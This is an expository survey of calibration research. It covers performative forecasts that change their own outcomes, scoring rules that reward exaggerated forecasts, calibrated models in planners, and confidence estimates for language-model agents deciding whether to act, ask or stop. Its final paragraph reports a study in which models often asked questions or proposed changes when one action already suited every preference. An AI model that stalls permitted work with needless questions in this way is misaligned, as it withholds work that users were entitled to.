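If a car forecasts a collision and brakes, the collision may not happen. Researchers call a forecast that affects its own outcome "performative". Calibration is hard to interpret for such forecasts, because a useful one may prevent the event it predicts.

Suppose a hospital has never used a certain drug. A calibrated model predicts a 40 per cent risk of a heart attack for one group of patients and 10 per cent for another. The hospital then gives the first group the drug, which halves their risk. The 40 per cent forecast is now twice the observed frequency, although the model has helped the hospital prevent heart attacks.

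van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider two groups of patients who were previously all treated or all untreated, and a model that leads doctors to treat only one group. If the model is calibrated both before and after doctors use it, the treatment has no effect in any group where the policy changed. The model was therefore of no use for deciding whom to treat.

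Losing calibration does not show that a model helped, either. In another example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with a good predicted chance of survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment and die sooner, which makes the model better at distinguishing patients who survive longer from those who die earlier. To find out whether a model helps, the researchers recommend a trial that gives only some randomly selected care-givers access to it. They also recommend predicting what would happen under each treatment, which requires evidence about treatments that a patient did not receive.

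A forecaster who aims for a good score may have a reason to influence events. Suppose that when a newspaper puts the chance of a bank run at p, the actual chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 60 per cent is self-consistent, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and its expected squared error is 0.24. But a forecast of 100 per cent raises the actual chance to 80 per cent and has an expected squared error of 0.20. The newspaper would therefore get a better score by exaggerating, which would also make a bank run more likely.

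*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that when a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is usually not self-consistent, meaning it doesn't match the probabilities that result from making it. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, some scoring rule brings the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as desired, but that rule must penalize the same error far more at some probabilities than at others. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this closeness, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the forecast with the best expected Brier score was an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

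Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss training a forecaster to match the latest outcomes without accounting for its own influence. In the bank example, a forecast of 100 per cent would be followed by forecasts of 80, 70 and 65 per cent, approaching the self-consistent 60 per cent. But there can be several self-consistent forecasts, such as 10, 60 and 90 per cent in their own example of a bank run. Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent are equally well calibrated and have the same expected squared error, but the difference between them matters to depositors.

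### Calibrated models in planners

Experiments can partly answer whether calibration improves a planner's decisions. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) recalibrated learned models that planners use to predict the results of their actions. They required only probabilistic calibration, the overall match between stated quantiles and outcomes described in the section on numerical outcomes.

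In one test, a planner ordered perishable goods for a supermarket, using sales records for the 100 best-selling items at a chain in Ecuador. It forecast demand, simulated 5,000 random sequences of orders over five days, and placed the first order of the best sequence. Wasted units and unmet demand counted equally as losses.

| Planner | Units wasted | Units of unmet demand | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
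| Recalibrated forecasts | 7,466 | 9,327 | 16,793 |
| Original forecasts | 3,148 | 17,358 | 20,506 |
| Stock 1.5 times the expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | 25,516 |

Malik and colleagues report a 14 per cent improvement from recalibration, but these figures imply 18 per cent. The original planner ordered too little, which suggests its forecasts understated the chance of high demand.

Recalibration also helped a system that tried out options to learn which were best. The system chose the option with the highest plausible reward, so its choices depended directly on its uncertainty estimates. Recalibration raised the total reward from 208 to 604 on one real data set and from 558 to 678 on another. It made almost no difference on artificial data that fitted the original model's assumptions. In a simulation of a running robot, the recalibrated planner needed half as much experience as the previous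 leading method.

Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average value for a policy, but only if it is calibrated on the situations and actions that the policy produces. Suppose two actions appear equally often in the training data, and one succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that gives both actions a 50 per cent chance of success is calibrated on these data, but it would undervalue a policy of always taking the first action. Malik and colleagues also note that a miscalibrated model may still lead to good decisions if it ranks the actions correctly.

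Later experiments also found benefits. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) recalibrated a system that searches for the minimum of an unknown function by choosing which points to evaluate. The average result improved on all four test functions, most clearly on one where it fell from −0.378 to −1.029, but each average covered only five runs. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*, got better results from one well-calibrated model than from the usual combination of several models.

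A calibrated model may still predict the wrong thing for the decision. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested four models of a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among fixed and moving obstacles. All four passed a calibration test. One had only half the prediction error of another, yet the robot performed about equally well with both. Wang then kept the model and planner fixed and changed the penalty for risky plans:

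| Penalty based on | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% |
| The model's uncertainty | 34% |
| Collisions in past runs | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty made the robot less safe because the model was often confident near moving obstacles it had already detected, where it could predict what would happen next, including a collision. The distance measure also had direct information about where the obstacles were, which explains part of its advantage. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't see everything relevant and a small change in its path can cause a large loss.

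The supermarket's orders depended mostly on demand, so recalibrating the demand forecasts directly addressed the ordering decision. By contrast, the robot's uncertainty estimate covered its next position, not its chance of colliding. Similarly, *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that improvements in planning followed a decision-based measure more closely than prediction error.

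### Acting, asking or stopping

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also need to decide when to continue and when to involve a person. The confidence in the top answer is enough for some of these choices:

| Choice | Is calibrated confidence enough? |
|---|---|
| Continue or stop, if every failure has the same loss | Yes, if it is the probability that the whole task will succeed |
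| Follow the likeliest interpretation or ask, if every misunderstanding has the same loss | Yes, preferably checked separately for each interpretation |
| The same, if some misunderstandings are much worse | Only if the confidence is very high or very low |
| Which question to ask | No, the other interpretations matter |
| Which of several actions to take | No, each action needs its own forecast |

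Choosing whether to continue or stop is like choosing whether to answer or abstain, and confidence calibration is enough for that choice. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that language models use an internal form of confidence when they decide whether to answer or abstain. For a longer task, confidence in the next step is not enough, because if each of ten steps has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent.

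In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) therefore used a proper scoring rule to train an agent's confidence at each step to predict the task's final outcome. The tests used recorded attempts at text-based household tasks, games and online shopping. Before training, confidence barely distinguished successful attempts from failures. Afterwards, the area under the ROC curve, for which 0.5 is chance, was between 0.68 and 0.85. The tenth of steps with the highest confidence led to success about 4.3 times as often as average. The confidence therefore ranks steps usefully, but an agent that stops when its confidence falls below 70 per cent also needs steps rated at 70 per cent to lead to success about 70 per cent of the time.

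*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports the opposite problem in one method, which looked well calibrated but, much like a base-rate forecaster, barely beat chance at separating successes from failures. The paper's own method splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, estimates a confidence for each from the record of the agent's actions, and combines them. It was better calibrated than the alternatives and led to better decisions about which results to trust. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) instead estimated success from the model's internal activity, and found this more reliable than the confidence in the model's text.

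An agent may be confident that it can carry out a request but unsure what the request means. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has agents report confidence in the action and uncertainty about the request as separate numbers. The second number is not enough to decide what to ask. Suppose a request has three possible meanings, and the most likely has probability 0.6. If the probabilities are (0.6, 0.4, 0), asking whether the user means the first will reveal which meaning is right. If they are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the same question leaves two meanings possible 40 per cent of the time.

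An agent can sometimes act without asking even when its confidence is low. If a guest is equally likely to be vegetarian or vegan, the agent can book a vegan restaurant without finding out which. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise such cases. In its scheme, an agent should act if one action suits every possible preference, ask if each preference can be met but no single action suits them all, and propose the least disruptive permitted change if the request is impossible. The models could identify requests that needed a question or a change, but they also often asked or proposed a change when one action already suited every possible preference.
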